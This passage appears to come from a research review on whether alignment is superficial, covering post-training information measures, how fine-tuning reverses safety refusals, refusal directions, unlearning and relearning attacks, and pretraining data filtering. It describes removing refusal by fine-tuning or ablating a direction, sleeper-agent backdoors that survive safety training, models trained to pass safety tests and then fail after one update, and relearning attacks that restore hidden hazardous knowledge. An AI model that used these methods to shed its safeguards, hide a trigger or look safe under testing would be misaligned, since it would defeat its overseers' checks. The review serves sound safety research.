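The pretrained models needed far longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%. It needed 25 million bits to reach 68.5% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase". SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%.

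After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. SmolLM3's scores also rose, from at most 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from at most 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

Both sides of the argument can cite these results. Getting a pretrained model to do fairly well takes a few hundred bytes, which supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. But post-training made strong performance available with almost no additional bytes, and none of the programs for the pretrained SmolLM3 came close to the post-trained score on GSM8K. Someone who wants to use the model would call that a large change, even if much of the underlying ability came from pretraining.

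The 6.2-gigabyte figure is probably much too high. It is about the size of all SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program presumably stored a complete fine-tuned model. A program that instead stored the training data, at most 30 million bits, and repeated the same training should produce the same model in less than a thousandth of the space. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested programs with the full dataset, but only at learning rates of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$, while they trained the complete models at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$. The figure may be so high only because they didn't test programs with the full dataset at $10^{-6}$.

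The comparison also counts the effects of some earlier training as effects of post-training. The pretrained checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage, but both model families had further training before post-training began, and some of Olmo 3's was aimed at mathematics. A checkpoint from just before supervised fine-tuning would be a fairer starting point.

Another problem is that post-training for both models included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval. A short program may have worked afterwards because the models had been trained on those tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this, and also ran the comparison on translation and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

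### Replies to earlier critics

Raghavendra and colleagues object that accuracy keeps rising with more fine-tuning examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that reaching a very high score may take any amount of information, which is why their definition includes the target score. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. They set no limit on how long a "short" program can be or how low a "high" score can be, so someone can always defend the hypothesis by accepting a longer program or a lower score.

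They also see no reason to follow Chen and colleagues in calling knowledge superficial only if a new output matrix can extract it from the last hidden state. But the two groups measure different things. A short prompt can change the computation in every layer, so its success doesn't show that fine-tuning changed only the model's last step.

The third reply concerns BitDelta, a 2024 method that compresses the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per weight, with little loss of performance. The BitDelta paper takes this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. But for SmolLM3, one bit per weight comes to a hundred times the size of the largest fine-tuning dataset in the program-length study. BitDelta is useful for storing many fine-tuned models, but its compressed size greatly overestimates how much information fine-tuning added.

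### Limits of measuring by program length

Every measured length is an upper bound, so shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten theirs by combining compressed examples with a few trained weights, but this didn't help. They can't tell whether this means their programs are close to the shortest possible. They also couldn't measure how long a program would have to be without a model, so the claim that these tasks are complex to begin with rests on common sense.

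The lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a program of several megabytes but could exceed the entire length of a 4,358-bit program that is mostly script.

A short program may also take a very long time to run, since the definition doesn't limit computing time. A script of perhaps a few thousand bits could load a proof checker, which counts as a free library, and train the model for months on theorems that it generated itself. The model could then prove theorems much harder than any the base model can prove, and few people would call that a change of format. The programs in the study were much more modest, but those with compressed examples did retrain the model before answering.

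The biggest limit for judging preference training is that none of the tasks tests a model's values, its honesty or whether it refuses dangerous requests. IFEval comes closest to what preference training is for, but it checks only simple rules that a computer can verify. A program that raises a model's IFEval score could also make the model flatter its users, and neither the score nor the program's length would show this.

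## How easily safety training is reversed and what that shows

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training can remove much of this refusal while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact. This can happen even when the new data are harmless. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on three ordinary tasks raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to between 3% and 23%. Gemma 1.1 7B's rate rose from 1.8% to at most 2.9%, so the effect varies a good deal between models.

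The ease of removing refusal shows only that the change made by safety training is easily reversed. Whether that change is also confined to few tokens, directions or parameters depends on why it reverses so easily. Many people nevertheless take the finding as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, arguing that safety training must have added a thin layer to a model that otherwise stayed the same.

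### The first few tokens

Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of the harmful requests in Qi and colleagues' tests. To see how far into a response the effect of alignment reaches, they took harmful answers that another model had written and compared the aligned and base models at each position $k$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\bigr)$$

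Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer before token $k$. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer has started, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

An extreme case shows why ordinary tests miss this. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, but the model would still complete the answer with certainty if given that token. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model looks safe in those tests.

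Qi and colleagues also ran a reproduction test, in which they started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue. The rate of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2% for Llama 2 and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. The base models evidently knew how to continue a refusal. But the researchers supplied this opening only for harmful requests, so the models did not have to decide which requests to refuse, as an aligned model must.

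The decline in divergence also needs a baseline, because Lin and colleagues found that base and aligned models differ less as a response goes on even for ordinary instructions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides one by counting the tokens that a base model favoured more than an aligned model did. For harmful requests, the count fell from 45 at the start of the response to 35 at later positions, a drop of 22%. For harmless requests, it fell from 30 to 25, or 17%, so on this measure most of the decline has little to do with safety. The two models came from different Llama releases, which adds some noise to the comparison.

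Better evidence comes from protecting the opening tokens while fine-tuning the rest. Qi and colleagues designed a defence that multiplies each token's usual training gradient by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely than it was in the aligned model. If the token becomes ten times as likely, the weight falls to 0.02 at $\beta_t=2$, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, and to 0.89 at $\beta_t=0.1$, the value used for later tokens.

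Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful responses to 89% with the ordinary loss, but only to 5% with a loss that limits changes to the opening tokens. The model still learned harmless tasks nearly as well with the second loss, although its maths accuracy was 37% rather than 42%. Changes to the opening tokens therefore seem to account for most of the reversal. The test doesn't show that the rest of the refusal behaviour survived, because the model always generated its own opening.

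### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people who write training examples don't naturally start with a harmful answer and then refuse. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to start with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that the reward would penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation that applies even when the training data contain complete refusals. They start from the observation that a base model becomes more confident about the next token once a response has taken a clear course. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss for the correct token $y$ with respect to the logit $z_k$ is

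$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%, the gradient on that word's logit is −0.99. If it gives a later word 99%, the gradient is −0.01. Training therefore pushes the first word up 99 times as hard.

DPO also trains the model to make the harmful response less likely. But if the model assigns 99% probability to the next token of a harmful answer, the push against that token starts out just as weak.

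Lyu and colleagues prove a general version. If the base model gives every token after some position a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then at those positions

$$\bigl\|\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\bigr\|<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights. They conclude that the later probabilities stay close to the base model's throughout training. The theorem also requires small training steps, which together cap how far the weights can move, so some of the result comes from that condition.

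The assumption of near-certainty is too strong for real text. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, the average gradient on the correct token's logit is still half its maximum, and a refusal has many more later tokens than opening ones. Gradients probably do shrink after the opening, but that can't fully explain why later tokens change so little.

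### Moving the change to later tokens

Safety training can change a model's predictions for later tokens if the training data include refusals at those positions. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. This greatly increased the model's divergence from the base model at later positions. When a reply had already started harmfully, the model continued harmfully 3% to 5% of the time, compared with 42% to 57% before. Its win rate on general requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

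*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for preference training. It measures how strongly a model suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a response. Averaged over three models, this measure was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the paper's staged version. The concentration at the start of the response therefore results from how developers usually train, and preference training can also change the model's behavior further into the response.

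Deeper safety training only partly solves the problem. Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained with Qi and colleagues' method could still switch to a harmful response in the middle of a refusal, and did so in 18% to 34% of their tests. Training the model to recover from the worst of these lapses, wherever they occurred in a response, reduced the rate to between 3% and 6%.

Where the change appears in a response also depends on where the model decides whether to comply. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The trained and untrained models differed throughout the assessment and most near the decision, and the difference faded in the reply. An ordinary chatbot has no separate decision step, so its first few words serve as one, though those words may still depend on a lot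 of computation about the request.

A model can also carry information about harm that its next token doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of responses. The hidden state at this marker distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones, more clearly as the response got longer. The response's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. A base model might carry the same information, so this isn't yet evidence that safety training put it there.

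### A small addition to the weights

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined how safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights. They trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each request combined a task with an object, because the same task can be safe or unsafe depending on the object, as with designing a bicycle or a bomb. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning to make the models output a null token for unsafe combinations.

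If safety training changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, its output for a hidden vector $a$ becomes

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa+\Delta W\,a$$

In the late layers, $\Delta W\,a$ was close to zero for safe requests and larger for unsafe ones. It also lay mostly in directions that $W$ cannot produce. For example, if $W$ writes only to the first two of three components and $\Delta W$ raises the third for unsafe requests, later layers can easily distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones.

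Jain and colleagues then multiplied $\Delta W$ by a factor $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 mainly changed the response to unsafe requests, and going above 1 made the refusals stronger. Scaling $\Delta W$ is more informative than fitting a new steering vector or adapter because it uses the change that training made. The hidden states of some harmful requests resembled those of safe requests, so $\Delta W$ had little effect on them, which may be why they got past safety training.

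The artificial task made a simple change more likely because every refusal was the same single token. Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared base models with chat versions, so the differences include everything the models learned after pretraining.

Li and Kim similarly propose, in their superficial safety alignment hypothesis, that safety training teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. Even if they are right, the rule for choosing may be complicated.

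### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's hidden states largely controls refusal. Removing that direction made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions in three aligned models for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

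Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The wording of the refusals varied, with some directions producing remarks about not being human and others producing warnings about illegality.

Removing the safety direction eliminated most refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a single direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal eliminated most refusals of every kind. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds share a common core and that each adds features of its own.

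The reported figures are not entirely consistent. Removing the main safety direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals on a mixed set of requests, which is surprisingly low if safety refusals had largely disappeared.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found groups of up to five perpendicular directions, and every positive combination of the directions in a group controlled refusal. As with the perpendicular steering vectors that Cai and colleagues fitted, finding five such directions doesn't prove that safety training made five separate changes.

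Joad and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that base models already refuse many requests, and that refusal directions from aligned models also work in base models. This is some of the best support for the superficial account of refusal, since safety training may have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining already built.

### Drifting back after fine-tuning

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that alignment is fragile because it is trained on relatively little data. They treat training as compression, since a model that predicts a dataset better can encode it in fewer bits. Their theory predicts that further training worsens the model's compression of earlier datasets, and more so the smaller the dataset. Alignment datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, so the model drifts back towards its pretrained behaviour.

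The preference dataset is much smaller than the pretraining dataset. If the preferred responses in Olmo 3 7B's 200,000 preference pairs averaged 500 tokens, they would amount to about a 60,000th of the text in its main pretraining stage. But an explanation based on size applies regardless of what the small dataset taught. A small set of new facts should be as fragile as a small set of polite refusals, so this kind of fragility isn't evidence that alignment changed only style.

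Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model the same drift through individual training steps. Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives an aligned response. In the simplest case, with one-token responses and a single prompt, a step of supervised fine-tuning changes $S$ in proportion to

$$S(1-S)\Bigl[\sum_i(q_i^+-q_i^-)\,p_i\;-\;S\sum_i(q_i^+)^2+(1-S)\sum_i(q_i^-)^2\Bigr]$$

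Here $p$ is the distribution of responses in the new training data, $q^+$ is the model's distribution over its aligned responses, and $q^-$ is its distribution over its other responses. Huang and colleagues call the first sum the driving force and the rest the rebound force.

Suppose $S$ is 0.9 and the new data favour neither kind of response, so the driving force is zero. If the model has ten equally likely responses of each kind, the rebound force is −0.08. If its refusals all use the same words, the force is −0.89, about 11 times as strong. If $S$ is instead 0.1, with ten equally likely responses of each kind, the force is +0.08, which pushes the model back towards alignment.

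The "rebound" force is the part of ordinary training that lowers the probability of the responses the model currently produces most often. It has no term that refers to pretraining. In the example with ten responses of each kind, it pulls $S$ towards 0.5, whatever the base model did. When a model trains on its own responses, the driving force exactly cancels the rebound force, so it has no net effect.

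The experiments broadly fit the equation, although Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the forces directly. They trained base models to respond safely and then reversed the training. Safety quickly fell to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour lost it just as quickly when trained on benign responses. Models trained on less varied safety data lost their safety faster.

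Huang and colleagues took reversed models whose safety scores were close to the base model's and repeated the original safety training on them. Models that had previously received more safety training became safe again faster. The researchers found the same pattern in models trained to write positive or negative text. This is the most useful result for judging restoration tests, because it shows that a reversed model can match the base model on a behavioural test and still carry traces of its earlier training.

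All of this work used supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues leave DPO and RLHF to future research.

### Reversal is also training

Most of the corrections in earlier sections left the model's weights frozen. Reversing safety training with further training changes the weights, so it can teach new behaviour as well as uncover old behaviour. When a model starts answering dangerous requests again, we can't tell from its answers alone which happened.

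The harmful answers a model gives after its safety training is reversed may not have been in its pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pretrained small models on facts about which compounds cause which outcomes in an artificial medical world. The data included texts that described side effects, but none that went from a dangerous outcome back to its cause. After safety training, the models refused direct harmful requests. After further harmless fine-tuning, they answered 43% of them, apparently by reversing facts learned in the safe direction. Only removing the dangerous outcomes altogether brought the rate close to zero, and the models then lost much of their general accuracy.

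Li and colleagues also pretrained a model on text with short safety judgements inserted throughout. After the same kind of fine-tuning, this model answered only 2% of harmful requests. Safety behaviour may be much harder to remove when it starts in pretraining. But the model had also learned to check its own writing and stop when the text became unsafe, which could explain the improvement instead.

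Fast reversal is also a poor measure of how superficial a behaviour is, because it happens in both directions. Light safety training stops a base model from answering many harmful requests. By that measure, the base model's willingness to answer would be superficial too, even though it came from pretraining.

Some behaviours that fine-tuning adds are hard to remove. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to behave well unless a particular cue appeared in the prompt. The hidden behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. This counts against any theory in which dataset size alone determines how long a behaviour lasts. A likely reason is that later training rarely included the cue, and so did little to change the behaviour tied to it.

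Two models with identical behaviour can respond very differently to the same update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* with a network of two linear layers. Replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged, because $A^{-1}A$ cancels, but changes the gradients.

A model with two weights that computes $w_2w_1x$ shows the effect. Its output is $x$ both when the weights are 1 and when $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$. For an input of 1, a small training step changes the output in proportion to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the same step changes the output about 50 times as much in the second case.

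Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained language models to pass safety tests but fail them after one harmless update. On one benchmark of harmful requests, a version of Llama 3.2 3B trained this way gave safe responses 95% of the time before the update and 9% afterwards. The ordinary version stayed above 97%. An update on maths problems had little effect even on the fragile version, and the researchers don't claim that normal training produces models like this. But the speed of reversal depends on how the weights are arranged, so it can't by itself measure how much safety training changed a model's behaviour.

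Safety training may change a model's outputs without fully changing its underlying representations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions.

### Refusal and the rest of preference training

Refusal is an unusual product of preference training because it often begins with one of a few stock phrases and base models can already produce it. According to Huang and colleagues' equation, such uniform responses should also be among the easiest to undo. A clear explanation or a correct proof has no comparable opening that could determine the rest of the response.

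Other effects of preference training can last longer. Olmo 3 7B's sycophantic agreement increased during DPO, and the increase persisted through the later RLVR stage. RLVR didn't aim to remove sycophancy, though, so we can't fairly compare this result with attempts to remove refusal. A fair comparison would apply the same further training to a model before and after DPO, and track how quickly refusal, sycophancy, response length and overconfidence return to their earlier levels.

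Supervised fine-tuning alone produced refusals in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so researchers can't attribute all refusal to preference training. Chen and colleagues restored lost refusals with a small change at the output, but this doesn't show which training stage had created them.

A model can lose its refusals and keep its abilities, but this is weaker evidence for the superficial account than it first appears, because the abilities it keeps are those of the aligned model, including any that preference training added. If preference training had made a model better at maths, and further training then removed only its refusals, the model would still be better at maths.

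## Experiments in which the true change is known

There is no independent record of what preference training changed in Llama 2 or Olmo 3, so researchers can't verify what a correction seems to show about those models, but they can test the method on models whose training they control. They can teach a model an ability and then train it to stop using it, choose which facts the model should lose, or keep a subject out of its pretraining. A diagnostic that is wrong about those models deserves little trust on a chatbot.

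Nearly all of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning or unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge). They test the diagnostics more than they test preference training.

### Covering an ability without removing it

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers on tasks that included counting how often the letters a, b or c appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count only b.

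The researchers built some of the fine-tuning data so that every string had exactly one more b than a. A model that could already count a's could then find the number of b's by counting the a's and adding one. Models that had seen very few b questions in pretraining took this shortcut and failed on strings without the pattern. The researchers call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

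These models did badly at counting a's after fine-tuning, but they still had the ability. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, could still predict the number of a's. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the new one worse.

Retraining the models to count a's also restored the ability, but any model can eventually learn to count a's. The researchers therefore gave the same training to a control model that had only ever learned to count b's. It needed 4,500 steps, and learned the task only at the higher of two learning rates. Fine-tuned models whose pretraining data included many b questions needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with few b questions in pretraining needed about 3,000, only a third fewer than the control. These slower models were the ones in which pruning had revealed a wrapper, so retraining speed alone would have been weak evidence that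 the ability had survived fine-tuning.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with language models that wrote short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. Within 30 to 300 steps, the loss fell to a level that a control model pretrained without twists never reached.

The stories themselves give weaker evidence. With the most effective method of suppressing twists, 12% of stories had a twist before retraining, the same as for the control. After 300 steps, 69% or 81% had one, depending on the learning rate, compared with 44% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the difference between 69% and 44% may be 11 stories against 7.

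The result also depends on the learning rate. The researchers fine-tuned the models at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. They had compiled the counting program directly into some models' weights, so they knew the original computation exactly. At the lower rate, the fine-tuned model still attended to the letter that the old program counted, but at the higher rate this changed when the data offered no shortcut.

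### How long a covered ability lasts

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, fine-tuned for much longer. Their transformer took a million steps to learn an artificial grammar with six ways to expand each symbol. They then fine-tuned it for up to ten million steps on text that used only three of the six.

The share of deleted rules in the model's output soon fell from half to almost zero. But when the context used deleted rules, the model could still interpret them and predict what came next nearly as well as possible. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

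The researchers explain the delay by two kinds of movement in the weights. A steady gradient keeps pushing a weight the same way, so after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ the weight has moved about $\eta t$. Random differences between training batches push it back and forth, which moves it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $d$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}}\approx\frac{d}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{noise}}\approx\left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

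If the steady push suppresses the deleted rules and the noise slowly erodes the model's knowledge of them, tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast and erosion nine times as fast. Experiments at three learning rates matched both predictions. Whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only suppresses it can therefore depend on how long the training runs.

The same study also shows that slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, although the comparison used a single run. After suppression but before erosion, the model relearned the three higher levels of the grammar faster than a randomly initialised model learned them. It relearned the lowest level more slowly, even though its hidden states still represented those rules, because fine-tuning had made the rules very improbable and retraining had to undo that first.

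Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model pretrained on English and French. After fewer than 100 steps of fine-tuning on English alone, the model stopped writing French. It recovered immediately if French text returned soon afterwards, but it relearned French much less well after longer fine-tuning on English.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Retraining can also teach a model something new, which makes recovery hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by choosing facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They tried to make a model unlearn all of the facts, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest.

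Learning when one treaty was signed doesn't help anyone guess whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the retrained model gets that question and many others like it right, the answers must have been in its weights already, and the retraining only made the model use them.

Deeb and Roger define complete removal as

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ is the weights before unlearning, $U$ is the unlearning procedure, and $I$ is the information that one quantity gives about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning would look no different.

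"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" applies three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then retrains the model on 628 questions about the unlearned facts and tests it on 157 others. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test questions divided by the original model's, after both receive the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

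This measure counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 62% after retraining. The recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%, but a model that guessed every answer would have a rate of 36%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the recovery rate to about 82%, so most of the knowledge was still there by either calculation.

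The design also has good controls. Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the test birthdays never exceeded 31%, so retraining on some birthdays taught it little about the others.

In another experiment, the facts were known to be only hidden. The first half of a model's layers was trained until the model got 98% of the birthdays right. Those layers were then frozen, and the second half was trained to conceal some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays was 35%. Retraining the model on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%, so the test correctly indicated that the facts were still in the model.

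The test recovered much less when the model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes from fine-tuning are relatively superficial and easy to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but this result is a reason not to assume that behaviour from preference training is as hard to remove as pretrained knowledge.

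Poor recovery doesn't prove that the facts were removed, because a model could still store each one in a separate part of its network. Retraining on some facts might then fail to recover the others. The design also doesn't suit a general skill such as coding, which researchers can't easily divide into independent parts.

It could be adapted to preference training, though.

Researchers could pick a random favourite in each of 1,000 unrelated pairs of answers and use DPO to train a model on those choices. They could then fit a small correction to the base model on 800 pairs and test it on the other 200. The correction could produce answers in the right format, but it should predict the 200 random favourites no better than chance. A restoration test on the same 200 pairs would show whether one correction could undo choices that were not used to fit it.

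### What brings the facts back

Later studies have used the split to compare unlearning methods. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, retrained Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. RMU, a common unlearning method, pushes the hidden states for unwanted text towards a random vector. MLP Breaking makes the output of the model's feed-forward layers perpendicular to their original output. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last row adds two techniques that steer unlearning away from the strongest directions in the hidden states.

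| Method | Dates: unlearned | Dates: retrained | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Cybersecurity: retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with both additions | 25.9 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 68.4% on dates and 57.6% on cybersecurity. RMU had therefore hidden nearly everything that it seemed to remove.

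Xiao and colleagues trace this to the few directions along which hidden states vary most. Standard unlearning mainly changes those directions, and retraining easily changes them back. In a simplified model, the share of the change along direction $k$ that retraining reverses is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along a strong direction, it reverses only about 2% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

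Here, a change concentrated in few activation directions is also easily reversed. The researchers found the same pattern with other unlearning losses. One method they tested adapts DPO by treating the text to be forgotten as the rejected response, so the finding may matter for preference training too. But low recovery with the best method doesn't prove that the method removed the facts, because it is designed to resist this kind of retraining.

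The form of the retraining text can matter more than its subject. In an experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text about the same people in a different format didn't bring back forgotten facts about them, but sentences of the same form about other people did. This is another reason for caution when retraining fails, because the researchers may have used the wrong format.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a looser version of the split for 18 concepts. It retrains the model on paragraphs about each concept, leaving out direct answers to the test questions. The evidence is weaker than with independent facts, because a paragraph can contain clues to an answer without stating it.

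Fine-tuning on unrelated data can undo an erasure. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), networks relearned an erased logical clause when researchers fine-tuned them on other clauses. The weights mostly moved back along the direction in which the erasure had shifted them, which fits a directed reversal better than random drift.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on new facts hid many old ones through a single shared shift. In some settings, continuing the same fine-tuning removed the shift and the old facts returned, even though none of them appeared in the training data. Someone who tested the model before then would have wrongly concluded that it had lost them. In a pretrained model, the shift could remain if it kept helping with the new facts.

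### Models that never learned the material

The opposite case is a model with little or nothing to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to hazardous biology, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They compared these models with one trained on unfiltered data and with models that had defences added after pretraining.

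The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens from the missing subject. Earlier defences added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps.

An even clearer comparison came from training the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which could teach them little about the subject. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the hidden states for unwanted material, so the circuit-broken model must still have had the knowledge. The filtered models didn't improve with the same training.

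O'Brien and colleagues also gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models then answered well. The prompt supplied the missing knowledge, as the shift adapters did with the arbitrary cipher.

How much more retraining a model needs after data filtering than after RMU varies widely between studies. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Retraining it to the normal model's loss on biology text took 13 million tokens after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the largest models needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after filtering individual tokens.

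The amount of training a model needs to relearn a subject can also depend on something other than missing knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a pretraining set, then interrupted pretraining at intervals to train the model not to predict some of those documents. At about a billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to reach an unfiltered model's loss, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. Part of this twentyfold difference may come from medical knowledge that the filter missed, but I suspect much of it comes from obstacles to relearning that the suppression created, as with the lowest level of the artificial grammar.

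Bakman and colleagues showed that the arrangement of the weights matters too. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled some weights without changing any output, then retrained the models for 293 steps.

Without rescaling, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. Rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy to 69.3%. A different rescaling slowed the unfiltered model, which then took 225 steps to reach 60%, compared with 150 for the filtered model without rescaling. Judging by relearning speed would therefore suggest that the unfiltered model contained less knowledge of the subject, even though it was the one that had been trained on it.

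Rosati and colleagues go too far in concluding that the apparent resistance of filtered models is an artefact of how their weights are arranged. A model can raise its accuracy on the training questions by memorising them, so questions outside the training set are a better test. On those, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the ordinary unfiltered model 60.0%. With three runs each, this gap is neither firm evidence of a difference nor evidence of equality. The experiment also stopped long before 10,000 steps. It does show that relearning speed needs to be compared across several arrangements of the same weights.

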